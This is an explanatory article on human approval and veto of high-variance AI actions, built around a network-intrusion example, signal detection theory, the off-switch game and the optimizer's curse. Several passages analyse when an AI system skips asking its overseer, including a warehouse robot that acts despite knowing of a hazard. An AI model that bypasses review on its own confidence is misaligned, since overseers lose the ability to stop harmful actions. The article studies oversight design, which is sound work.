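# Human review and veto of high-variance AI actions under time pressure

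## Approving, vetoing and delaying an AI system's action

In human review of AI actions, an AI system proposes a step, such as making a payment, changing a patient's insulin dose or shutting down a machine, and a person decides whether the system may take it. Review becomes difficult when the step could turn out very well or very badly and the person has only minutes to decide. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, to reduce the risks that technical safeguards leave.

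Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring a system and intervening in it, with interventions ranging from correcting a single output to retraining the whole system. When time is limited and the decision concerns one proposed action, the reviewer has three choices. The reviewer can approve the action, and the system carries it out, or veto it, and the default happens instead. The reviewer can also delay the action to gather information, but this uses up time.

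The default is whatever happens if nobody carries out the AI system's action. By convention its value is zero, and everything else is valued relative to it, even when the default is a bad outcome. For example, if the default will cost a firm $900,000 and the action will cost it $500,000, the action is worth $400,000. A delay ends in a later approval or veto, and the action may be worth less by then.

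A veto also has to work. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) require an effective overseer to have the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. They warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that malfunctions. Time pressure mostly limits the overseer's knowledge, since a reviewer may have a working button but too little time to find out whether to press it.

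### A running example

An intruder has broken into a company's network. An AI system that monitors the network proposes disconnecting the payment servers, and the engineer on duty has three minutes to decide. If the intruder is about to reach those servers, disconnecting them could prevent the theft of customers' card data. If the intruder is somewhere else, the company stops taking payments without any benefit. By default, the servers stay connected and the security team continues its ordinary response.

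Let the value of the cut-off, relative to that default, follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 5, in units of $100,000. The mean is the action's expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If the company faced the same evidence a great many times and cut off the servers every time, it would come out $100,000 ahead per case on average. The standard deviation, here $500,000, measures how far outcomes typically lie from the mean. A normal distribution is a bell curve, symmetrical about the mean, with outcomes growing rarer the further they lie from it. About 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean, here between a loss of $400,000 and a gain of $600,000. About 95% fall within two, between a loss of $900,000 and a gain of $1.1 million.

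The average is positive, but the cut-off has roughly a 42% chance of turning out worse than the default, because zero is only a fifth of a standard deviation below the mean of the bell curve. The cut-off has about a 1.4% chance of losing more than $1 million and about a 3.6% chance of gaining more than $1 million.

These figures represent what the engineer believes after discounting the gain the AI system claimed for its proposal. They are invented, and the bell curve is a simplification, since real losses from a break-in may not be symmetrical. The spread also depends on what the person judging the action knows. The intruder either has or has not found a way into the payment servers, and a colleague who had just read the right log file would have a narrower curve. Delay can be useful because it gives the engineer time to find such information.

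### High variance and what people confuse it with

The cut-off is a high-variance action, meaning that, given what the reviewer knows, it could turn out much better or much worse than the default. People use "risky" for this and several other properties.

An action can have high stakes, be irreversible or have a low expected value without having high variance. Switching a hospital to a well-tested backup generator during a power cut has very high stakes because patients depend on it, but it has very little variance because the outcome is predictable. Erasing a folder of worthless temporary files is irreversible, but the outcome is trivial and predictable. A low expected value means only that the average outcome is poor. Renewing a $50,000 licence for software that nobody uses is a near-certain loss, and a reviewer can veto it without considering the spread of possible outcomes.

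*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and test software, treats several such properties separately when it sets limits on automation. It defines consequence as the severity of the harm if the action is wrong, and ranks reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Reversibility can be partial, as with the payment servers, which the engineer can reconnect in an hour without getting back the customers who went elsewhere in the meantime. Defining consequence only as harm also leaves out the potential gain from a high-variance action, which a reviewer gives up by refusing it.

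Two more of the paper's criteria apply to the example. The first is whether an adversary can shape the information behind the action. An intruder who wants the company to stop trading might plant the signs that lead the AI system to propose the cut-off. The second is time-criticality, the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs for the review. If the engineer has three minutes and a proper check of the payment servers takes fifteen, the ratio is 0.2. The paper's rule excludes approval of each action when the ratio is below 1. This is a sensible rule for designers, but organisations can still ask the engineer to decide in three minutes, and how good that decision would be is an empirical question.

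### Four outcomes

An approval or a veto can each be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | The action should have gone ahead | The action should have been stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves | Right approval | Wrongful approval |
| Reviewer vetoes | Wrongful veto | Right veto |

With a 42% chance of a bad result, many sensible approvals will end badly. Whether a single action should go ahead therefore depends on whether its expected value is above zero, given the evidence a careful reviewer could have gathered in the time available. If the engineer approves on good grounds and the cut-off then costs the company $300,000, the approval was still right and the loss was bad luck. Judging decisions by their results is an acceptable substitute for this test over many cases, but it can easily mislead in a single case.

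Definitions of good oversight tend to give wrongful approvals more attention than wrongful vetoes. Gaube and colleagues assess effectiveness by how far oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm from the AI system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, in EDPS (2025), asks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", achieved by preventing harm but also by promoting fairness and improving the quality of decisions. If only harms are counted, a wrongful veto matters only when the default is itself harmful, as it is when an intruder is already in the network. Vetoing a purchase that would have made a profit would not count as a harm. The most demanding form of effectiveness that Gaube and colleagues describe does cover such vetoes, because it requires the overseer to leave sound outputs alone as well as correct faulty ones, and so also limits the risks that human intervention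 introduces.

Both errors have well-known psychological causes. Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated system's output, or its lack of warnings, instead of checking, and it makes wrongful approvals more likely. Algorithm aversion, the rejection of an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm does better than the alternative, makes wrongful vetoes more likely.

### Discrimination and the approval threshold

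A reviewer whose approval threshold is so high that no action can meet it will never make a wrongful approval. This record doesn't show discrimination, which is how well a reviewer tells good actions from bad ones, because someone who had read none of the proposals could match it by refusing them all.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint stimuli, separates a reviewer's discrimination from their approval threshold. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes the theory's simplest form, in which the evidence in each case is a point on a line. Cases with a signal produce stronger evidence on average than cases without one, but the two groups form bell curves that overlap. The observer picks a point on the line, called the criterion, and answers "yes" to everything beyond it. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres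 of the two curves. When a reviewer judges an AI system's actions, the signal is that an action is good and "yes" means approval, so sensitivity is the reviewer's discrimination and the criterion is the approval threshold.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. It treats a system error as the signal, so a "hit" is an error the overseer catches. Treating correct outputs as the signal instead would not change the measure of how well overseers tell the two apart. The paper proposes a way to study overseers but does not establish how well real ones perform.

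Two numbers are enough to calculate both quantities. Let H be the share of good actions that a reviewer approves and F the share of bad actions that the same reviewer approves. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Then, in the theory's usual notation,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is discrimination and c the threshold. A higher c means a more reluctant reviewer, and *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of perception and mental imagery, calls such a criterion "conservative". Here are four invented reviewers, each with 100 good and 100 bad proposals to judge:

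| Reviewer | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 50 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 |

The last row needs a correction because z of zero is infinite. The usual one, which *Mistaking imagination for reality* also applies, adds half a case to the empty cell. Both shares are then equal, and equal shares always give a discrimination of zero, so the person who refuses everything distinguishes between proposals no better than the coin does.

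The balanced and the cautious reviewer are almost equally good judges, but they set different thresholds for approval. Which one a company should prefer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The cautious reviewer makes 14 fewer wrongful approvals but 34 more wrongful vetoes, and is therefore the better choice only if a wrongful approval does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a wrongful veto. Blanket refusal beats the cautious reviewer only if a wrongful approval does more than 25 times as much harm. In principle, reviewers can adjust their thresholds to these harms. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, another study of perception, describes the criterion as something an observer can adjust to the payoffs. When a reviewer's threshold is higher than the stakes justify, the resulting wrongful vetoes are conservative errors.

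A single error rate cannot show whether a reviewer's sensitivity or criterion has changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht make this point about laboratory tasks in which people watch for rare targets and detect fewer of them over time. Researchers had long attributed the decline to failing attention. A loss of sensitivity lowers detections and raises false alarms, whereas a more conservative criterion lowers both. But if false alarms are close to zero from the start, they have no room to fall, so nobody can tell the two explanations apart. A company has the same problem when its engineers begin to approve fewer good proposals. If they hardly ever approved bad ones before, the company cannot easily know whether they have become worse judges or merely more careful.

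### Where the reviewer stands on the scale of automation

When the reviewer doesn't answer, what happens next depends on how the organisation has arranged the review. The standard vocabulary for such arrangements comes from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed ten levels of automation. Later writers mostly use a version from 2000, which *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) adapts. The right-hand column below adds what happens at each level if the person doesn't respond.

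| Level | What the computer does | If the person says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has gone ahead |
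| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | The action has gone ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it selects to | The action has gone ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The action has gone ahead |

Level 5 requires a person's approval before the system acts. Level 6 is intervention by exception, in which the system proceeds unless a person stops it. From level 7 upwards, a person can at most interrupt or undo what the computer has begun. SKYbrary, an aviation safety library, publishes a simpler version of the scale for air traffic control. It places the decision aids then appearing at controllers' workstations at levels 2 to 5, where the system does not act without a person's approval.

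The step from level 5 to level 6 in the table reverses the effect of not answering. If the engineer is still reading when the three minutes run out, the payment servers stay connected at level 5, but the AI system disconnects them at level 6. The default, as the term is used here, is connected servers at both levels, and only the timeout rule differs. The scale has no level for delay, but the engineer can delay the action under approval in advance by not answering, whereas intervention by exception requires a deliberate order to hold.

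Sheridan later said that he never meant the levels of his scale as "a prescription for designing automation", according to Canellas and Haga (2020), who were writing about automated cars. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to the scale's single dimension, on which more automation must always mean less human control, and argues that designers can aim for a high degree of both. The objection has some force here, because an AI system might collect the alerts, analyse them and choose the response by itself, but still need the engineer's consent to touch the payment servers. Such a system is highly automated in the first three of the four stages that Sheridan and two co-authors distinguished in 2000 (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), and a person controls the fourth.

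Jobs like this existed before AI agents. *Supervisory Control Systems*, a 1983 chapter, describes operators of automated plants who have great responsibility but very little to do, and whose important interventions are rare and come at unpredictable times. Similarly, the engineer on duty may have spent weeks approving harmless proposals before the one about the payment servers arrives.

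## What a veto is worth when outcomes vary widely

The average cut-off in the running example is worth $100,000. An engineer with a veto raises that figure by stopping harmful cut-offs and lowers it by stopping helpful ones. The net effect depends on the spread of outcomes and the engineer's judgement and threshold, and a small game lets us calculate it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. Their robot wants whatever is best for the person, but it is unsure how much a particular action would be worth to her. Call that value U. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing her. It can announce the action and wait, and she then either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off. The two share the same payoff:

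| Robot's move | If the person would switch it off | If the person would allow the action |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Announces the action and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. If the robot waits, the expected value is E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over all the values U might have. If it doesn't wait, the best it can do is act when the average value of the action is positive and switch itself off when the average is negative, which gives E[U] or zero, whichever is larger. The difference is

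Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Δ as the robot's incentive to leave its off switch working. Because the robot and the person share the same payoffs, Δ is also the value that the person's veto adds. An organisation can use Δ as a measure of the veto's value when deciding whether a reviewer is worth having, even if its AI system doesn't resemble the robot in the game.

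The paper's first theorem concerns a person who knows U and always chooses correctly, allowing the action when U is zero or more and stopping it otherwise. Waiting for this person's decision gives U when U is positive and zero when it is negative, so waiting never does worse than acting at once or switching off, and Δ is never negative. Δ is positive whenever the action could either help or harm. When the average of U is positive, Δ equals the chance that the action is harmful multiplied by the average harm such an action does. When the average is negative, Δ equals the chance that the action is helpful multiplied by the average gain from such an action, because without the person the robot would have done nothing.

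In the running example, 58% of cut-offs would turn out better than the default, by $438,000 on average, and 42% would turn out worse, by $365,000 on average. An engineer who could tell them apart perfectly would keep all the gains and none of the losses. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the result is

μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where Φ is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below a point and φ is the height of the curve there. With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 5, this comes to 2.53. The company would make $253,000 per case, and the veto would account for $153,000 of it.

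If the mean stays at $100,000 but the standard deviation falls from $500,000 to $100,000, a perfect veto raises the expected value only to about $108,000, because just 16% of cut-offs would do harm and the harm would be small. If the review cost the company more than the $8,000 gained, through lost time, consulting even a faultless engineer would not be worthwhile.

### How the spread enters the formula

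The second theorem covers people who make mistakes. It assumes that U follows a normal distribution, and it uses a standard identity for such distributions. For a smooth function f with slope f′,

E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)].

Putting π in place of f gives the expected value of waiting:

E[π(U)U] = μE[π] + σ²E[π′].

To get Δ, subtract the value of the best choice without review. If μ is positive, that choice is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ from μE[π] leaves −μ(1 − E[π]), and 1 − E[π] is the probability of a veto. If μ is negative, the best choice without review is to do nothing, so there is nothing to subtract and μE[π] remains. This is −|μ| times the probability of approval. In both cases |μ| is multiplied by the probability that the person overrides what the robot would have done alone, which the paper calls a correction. Therefore

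Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ| Pr(correction).

The proof printed in the paper attaches the two cases to the wrong signs of μ, but it arrives at the same formula.

The quantity |μ| Pr(correction) is what the expected loss from the person's overrides would be if they had nothing to do with the merits of the action. The paper compares such overrides to lightning striking the robot. The gain from the veto is σ²E[π′] minus this loss. The slope π′ measures how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, so it reflects how well the person tells good actions from bad ones. Multiplying by the variance σ² makes good judgement worth more when outcomes vary more. The product grows more slowly than σ², though, because a wider distribution puts fewer cases near the point where the person's answer changes. For the perfect engineer, σ²E[π′] is 1.955 and the loss is 0.421, which again gives a gain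 of 1.53.

If σ is zero, the robot has no uncertainty about an action's value, so a person can at best agree with it, and any mistake she makes leads to a worse outcome. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because there is little doubt about what the car should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

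The paper models people between the toddler and the perfect judge with the curve π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). The larger β is, the more mistakes the person makes, mostly when little is at stake. As β grows without limit, the person's decisions approach coin tosses. An engineer who tossed a coin would stop half of the helpful cut-offs and half of the harmful ones, and the company's average gain would fall from $100,000 to $50,000.

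The paper tests whether designers should make AI systems as uncertain as possible so that human vetoes become valuable. In a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what the person wants, making the robot more uncertain than the signal warrants raises Δ but lowers the total value that the robot and person produce together. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

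### A careful reviewer and a hurried one

In the original game, the person knows what the action is worth but sometimes makes the wrong choice. An engineer with three minutes to decide is still trying to work out what the cut-off is worth. A small extension of the model can represent this uncertainty.

Suppose that the engineer's inspection of the logs produces a reading of U that is right on average but has an error with standard deviation τ. A sensible engineer doesn't take the reading at face value. The revised estimate lies between the original mean and the reading, at

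m = μ + w(reading − μ), with w = σ²/(σ² + τ²).

A careful engineer, with τ = 5, gives the reading a weight of 0.5, while a hurried one, with τ = 15, gives it only 0.1. If both engineers read the logs as showing that the cut-off is worth $600,000, the careful engineer's estimate rises from $100,000 to $350,000 and the hurried engineer's rises from $100,000 to $150,000.

The engineer approves when the revised estimate exceeds a threshold c. Here c is an amount of money and not the standardised criterion of signal detection theory. Over many cases the revised estimates form a bell curve around μ with standard deviation s = σ²/√(σ² + τ²), and the average value of the reviewed proposals is

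V = μΦ((μ − c)/s) + sφ((μ − c)/s).

The better the engineer's information, the larger s is. If the reading is perfect, τ is zero and s equals σ, and the formula reduces to the one for a perfect veto when c is also zero. If the reading is worthless, s is zero and the engineer approves every action whose average value is above the threshold.

The next table gives the results for the running example. "Helpful" and "harmful" refer to how a cut-off would turn out.

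| Reviewer | Threshold | Helpful cut-offs approved | Harmful cut-offs approved | Average value per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | none | 100% | 100% | $100,000 |
| Perfect | 0 | 100% | 0% | $253,000 |
| Careful | 0 | 82% | 33% | $197,000 |
| Hurried | 0 | 81% | 64% | $125,000 |
| Careful | $200,000 | 58% | 12% | $174,000 |
| Hurried | $200,000 | 33% | 17% | $78,000 |

With the threshold at zero, even the hurried engineer's review is worth having. The hurried engineer is poor at telling harmful cut-offs from good ones (d′ of about 0.5, against about 1.4 for the careful engineer), but outcomes vary so widely that catching a third of the harmful cut-offs adds $25,000 per case. The hurried engineer also approves more often, 74% of the time against 61%. This is the right response to weak evidence when proposals are good on average, because someone who has learned very little in three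 minutes has little reason to depart from what was already known, which favoured the cut-off.

If the threshold is raised to $200,000, the careful engineer loses $22,000 per case and still does far better than no review, but the hurried engineer loses $47,000 and now does worse. In terms of the second theorem, the hurried and cautious engineer's judgement adds 0.52 and the overrides subtract 0.74, so the veto is worth −0.22, or a loss of $22,000 per case.

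The same $200,000 threshold is much stricter for an engineer in a hurry. The careful engineer's estimate passes it once the value read from the logs reaches $300,000. The hurried engineer gives the logs so little weight that this value has to reach $1.1 million, and so approves only 26% of cut-offs. The company would be better off letting the AI system act alone if the threshold were above about $143,000 for the hurried engineer, or about $458,000 for the careful one.

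In this model the best threshold is zero, whatever the quality of the information. A higher threshold also blocks cut-offs with revised estimates between zero and that threshold, which are worth carrying out on average. These extra vetoes are conservative errors, and they make up 22% of all cases for the careful engineer and 47% for the hurried one.

All of this assumes that losing a dollar is exactly as bad as gaining a dollar is good. If losing $1 million would bankrupt the company, that loss should count as more than $1 million in the calculation, and a threshold that looks too high in dollars may then be correct.

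### When the proposals are bad on average

The case against the cautious engineer assumes that the AI system's proposed cut-offs are worth $100,000 on average. If they were loss-making instead, with the same standard deviation of $500,000, approving them all would cost the company an average of $100,000 per case, and refusing them all would cost nothing.

In these conditions, the hurried engineer with the $200,000 threshold makes about $8,000 per case, which is $108,000 better than approving everything. The careful engineer with the same threshold makes $79,000. With a threshold of zero, the hurried engineer would make $25,000 and the careful one $97,000, so a high threshold still costs money if the engineer knows how poor the proposals are.

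An engineer may well not know whether cut-offs gain or lose money on average. Suppose the hurried engineer still believes that they gain $100,000 on average when they actually lose $100,000. With a threshold of zero, this engineer approves far too many cut-offs, and the company loses about $14,000 per case. With a threshold of $200,000, the company gains about $25,000 per case, because the extra caution offsets the excess optimism. This is almost exactly the gain from a hurried engineer with correct beliefs and a threshold of zero. A threshold that would be a costly error when an AI system makes good proposals can therefore protect a company whose system makes bad ones. The engineer's refusal rate alone isn't enough to tell which kind of system the company has.

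### Counting mistakes and weighing them

The bell curve keeps the calculations short, but real gains and losses may be lopsided. In the year after the original paper appeared, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped both the bell curve and the assumption that people slip mainly when little is at stake. They argue that five numbers are enough, whatever the robot believes and however the person errs. These are the probability p that the action would help, the average gain G if it would, the average loss L if it would not, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each of these two cases, r₊ and r₋. Asking the person is then worth

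p r₊ G − (1 − p)(1 − r₋) L.

The theorem as printed has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but its proof uses the correct quantity. Review is better than acting at once when the losses the person prevents, (1 − p) r₋ L, exceed the gains the person blocks, p(1 − r₊) G.

A reviewer who is equally reliable at approving good actions and vetoing bad ones breaks even when their rate of correct decisions is pG divided by pG + (1 − p)L. This rate is 62% in the running example, but it would be 93% if the standard deviation were $100,000 instead of $500,000. A mediocre reviewer can therefore improve on an AI system acting alone only when outcomes vary widely.

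The value of a veto depends on how widely outcomes vary relative to their average. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with two versions of a story from Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game. A personal assistant called Rob must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. In the first version, the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 18. By the break-even formula, asking remains the better choice until about 31% of Alice's answers are misleading. In the second version, the range is just as wide but runs from −10 to 90, so Rob can be 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking is worth 40.5, and Neth shows that asking stops being worthwhile once about 1.2% of her answers are misleading.

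Calculating value from the five numbers, by multiplying a rate of correct decisions by an average gain, is exact only if people are equally reliable whether the stakes are large or small. The careful engineer with a threshold of zero approves 82% of helpful cut-offs and 33% of harmful ones, for which the formula gives a value of $157,000 per case. The true figure is $197,000, because the engineer mostly goes wrong in close cases, where mistakes lose little money, and recognises the very good and very bad cut-offs fairly reliably. A company that counted its engineer's mistakes without looking at their size would undervalue the engineer by $40,000 per case. It would overvalue an engineer who handled routine cases well and panicked when a great deal was at stake.

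Wängberg and colleagues mention millisecond stock trading as a setting where people decide badly because they can't process the data fast enough. Under the formula, having the final say is not in itself a reason to prefer a person there. If r₊ and r₋ fall far enough, the veto destroys value, even when the person understands the goal better than the machine.

### Deciding whether to ask

Neth mainly examines whether an AI agent would choose to ask, and gives two reasons why it might not. The first is that the agent may not value learning. A theorem I. J. Good published in 1967 shows that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, but it applies to agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will revise their beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth points out that an agent designed to give special weight to the worst case can prefer not to learn, because it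 also gives special weight to the risk of misleading evidence. Revising beliefs exactly also takes so much computation that real systems would at best approximate it.

The other reason applies even if the agent satisfies all of Good's conditions. When Rob asks Alice for permission rather than her opinion, he has to obey her answer. If 2% of her answers are misleading, Rob would book whatever she said, so hearing her opinion and then choosing freely is worth 40 to him, the same as booking straight away. Being bound by her answer is worth slightly less. A rational agent can therefore lose by handing over a decision, even though information alone can't hurt it. Similarly, if a company let its AI system treat an engineer's answer as one more piece of evidence, it would, on paper, never lose by consulting the engineer, but it would no longer have a veto.

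Once people can err, whether Rob asks Alice depends on what Rob already believed. Rob is sure and Alice is fallible, so Neth accepts that not asking looks reasonable if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. But Neth notes that the off-switch game was supposed to make AI systems safe without anybody having to get those beliefs exactly right.

This objection is strong, and the running example shows how large the effect can be. On the engineer's figures, a perfect veto is worth $153,000. An AI system that believed the cut-off to be worth $400,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000, would value the same veto at less than a dollar. Any cost of asking, or any doubt about the engineer, would then lead it to act alone. The formula for Δ is a sound way to work out what a reviewer is worth, but an overconfident system that applies it to its own proposals will skip review in the cases where it is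 most wrong. The company therefore has good reason to decide in advance which actions need approval, using its own estimates of the average and the spread.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything that matters. An engineer seldom does, since the AI system may have read thousands of log entries that the engineer hasn't seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when the person lacks information, asking them can be the wrong policy, even if they are perfectly rational and want the same thing as the AI system.

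Their main example is a person who wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI assistant has code for the job that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy kind, for 1.0, or the modern kind, for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth zero:

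| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she refuses when she has version 1.0, because running the code is worth −1 on average. She agrees when she has version 2.0, because running it is worth 2 on average. The average over all cases is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the pair gain 3 when legacy code runs on version 1.0 and lose 1 when it fails harmlessly on version 2.0. They gain 5 when modern code runs on version 2.0, and her veto on version 1.0 avoids a crash worth −5. The average is then 7/4, the best that any pair of policies can achieve.

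The person makes no error in either case. When the assistant always asks, she has to give the same answer for both kinds of code, so on version 1.0 she fears the crash and refuses even code that would have worked. When the assistant asks only about modern code, she can infer from the question that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues also show that if the assistant knows nothing relevant beyond what the person knows, or can pass on everything it has seen, there is a best policy in which it always asks. Giving the person more information never lowers the payoff when both sides coordinate perfectly, but between these extremes it can lead the assistant to ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always asks, for an average payoff of 1. If she sees the full number, the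 best policy has the assistant run one kind of code without asking, and the average rises to 4/3.

These results don't justify an AI system that bypasses its reviewer whenever it sees fit. They come from a game in which the assistant and the person have identical goals, know the game's structure and follow policies chosen to fit each other. In the file example, the company could get the same 7/4 by giving the assistant standing permission to run legacy code. But the results weaken the idea that an AI system should ask about everything if its reviewer is rational. An AI system can't pass on everything it has seen in three minutes, so the engineer, like the person in the game, has to give one answer for several different cases.

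In the models described so far, asking is also no burden and there is only one decision. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to a long series of decisions in which asking and overseeing can each be a burden. At each step, the AI agent acts or asks while the person trusts or oversees it, and the person can change the action only if the agent asks while being overseen. They prove that if the incentives of the agent and the person are coupled in a particular way and asking is a burden to the agent, a move towards autonomy that benefits the agent can't leave the person worse off. The designer has to set the burdens and penalties so that these conditions hold.

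They also ran two simulations. In one, an agent's planned route across a grid led through lava. The simulated overseer didn't know where the agent was going and, when it intervened, picked at random among the moves that avoided the lava. After the two had learned to work together, the agent asked the overseer near the lava and acted alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without any violations. So an overseer can be valuable while knowing very little, as long as it knows where the danger is and intervenes in the right places. But this overseer was never wrong about where the lava was, and the hurried engineer lacks that kind of knowledge. The second simulation used more realistic tasks involving software tools, with two language models playing the agent and the human, so neither simulation measured how real people would do.

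*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a warehouse example that combines hidden knowledge with a penalty for asking. A robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. The action is worth 430 to its operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is failing. She can't see the bracket and puts the chance of failure at 30%, so the action is worth 49 to her on average. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing. It could ask her, at a penalty of 100, but she would let the action proceed because her average is positive. The robot anticipates this and fetches the item without asking, which brings down the stack.

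The operator's veto works, and her arithmetic is correct for what she knows, but she wrongly treats the robot's question as uninformative. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the action every time it asked. By Tong's figures, the average value for this operator would then rise from 49 to 271, even after subtracting the value lost by asking. Without that understanding, she might still learn that the robot's fast retrievals were dangerous, but only gradually, from accidents such as dropped items and toppled stacks.

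Tong suggests designing the system so that its questions are credible, or so rare that they are informative. That is difficult when every action of a certain kind needs approval in advance. The proposal about the payment servers reaches the engineer in the same form as all the harmless ones, so the engineer can't tell from being asked whether this one is dangerous.

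## How far to discount the gains an AI system claims

Suppose the AI system estimates that disconnecting the payment servers will save the company $1 million, and the engineer refuses. The company may have lost less than $1 million by not acting. The AI system proposed this action because it rated it above the others it had considered, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. The engineer therefore has to discount the estimate before anyone can say whether the veto was a mistake.

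### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They imagine three options that are all worth zero. Someone estimates the value of each, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, so the person expects to gain 0.85 on average and gets nothing. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest one usually has a positive error.

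When options differ in true value, the best one is chosen for its actual value more often and the optimizer's curse weakens, though more slowly than the original paper suggested. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixes an error in that paper's simulation. If the true values of the three options lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as first reported.

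The same thing happens with actions like the cut-off. Suppose the AI system compares ten responses to a break-in. Their true values follow a normal distribution with a mean of $0 and a standard deviation of $500,000, and the errors in the system's estimates also have a standard deviation of $500,000. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $500,000 × √2, or about $707,000. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best estimate averages about $1.09 million. The action behind it is worth about $540,000 on average, so vetoing it would lose about half as much as the estimate implies.

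### Shrinking a claim

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what was known beforehand. The careful and hurried engineers did this with their readings of the logs, and the same formula works for an AI system's claim. Here μ and σ describe the true values of such actions, τ describes the error in the claim, and the claim gets the weight w = σ²/(σ² + τ²). With σ and τ both at 5, w is 0.5, which reduces a claim of 10.9 to an estimate of 5.4. If the errors are independent and the other assumptions hold, the engineer doesn't need to know how many options the system compared. A longer list makes a high winning claim more likely, but the estimate for a claim of 10.9 is still 5.4.

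The discount can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the system claims a gain of $1 million for one action, with an error of $200,000, and $1.4 million for another, with an error of $1 million. The discount leaves 86% of the first claim, or about $860,000, and 20% of the second, or $280,000. The second action also has a 27% chance of turning out worse than the default. A system that ranks actions by its raw estimates would still propose the second one, and in general it will favour actions whose gains it estimates imprecisely.

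High variance alone doesn't call for a heavy discount, because w, the share of a claimed gain to keep, depends on the size of the error relative to the real differences between actions. If those differences had a standard deviation of $100,000 and the error had one of $500,000, the engineer should keep only 4% of any claimed gain.

When the average action is worth zero, shrinking never turns a positive claim into a negative one, so a reviewer who cares only about expected value should approve any claimed gain, however heavily discounted. If the actions lose money on average (μ is negative), the claim has to exceed |μ|τ²/σ² before the action is worth approving. For example, if the average loss is $300,000 and the error is $1 million, the claim has to exceed $1.2 million.

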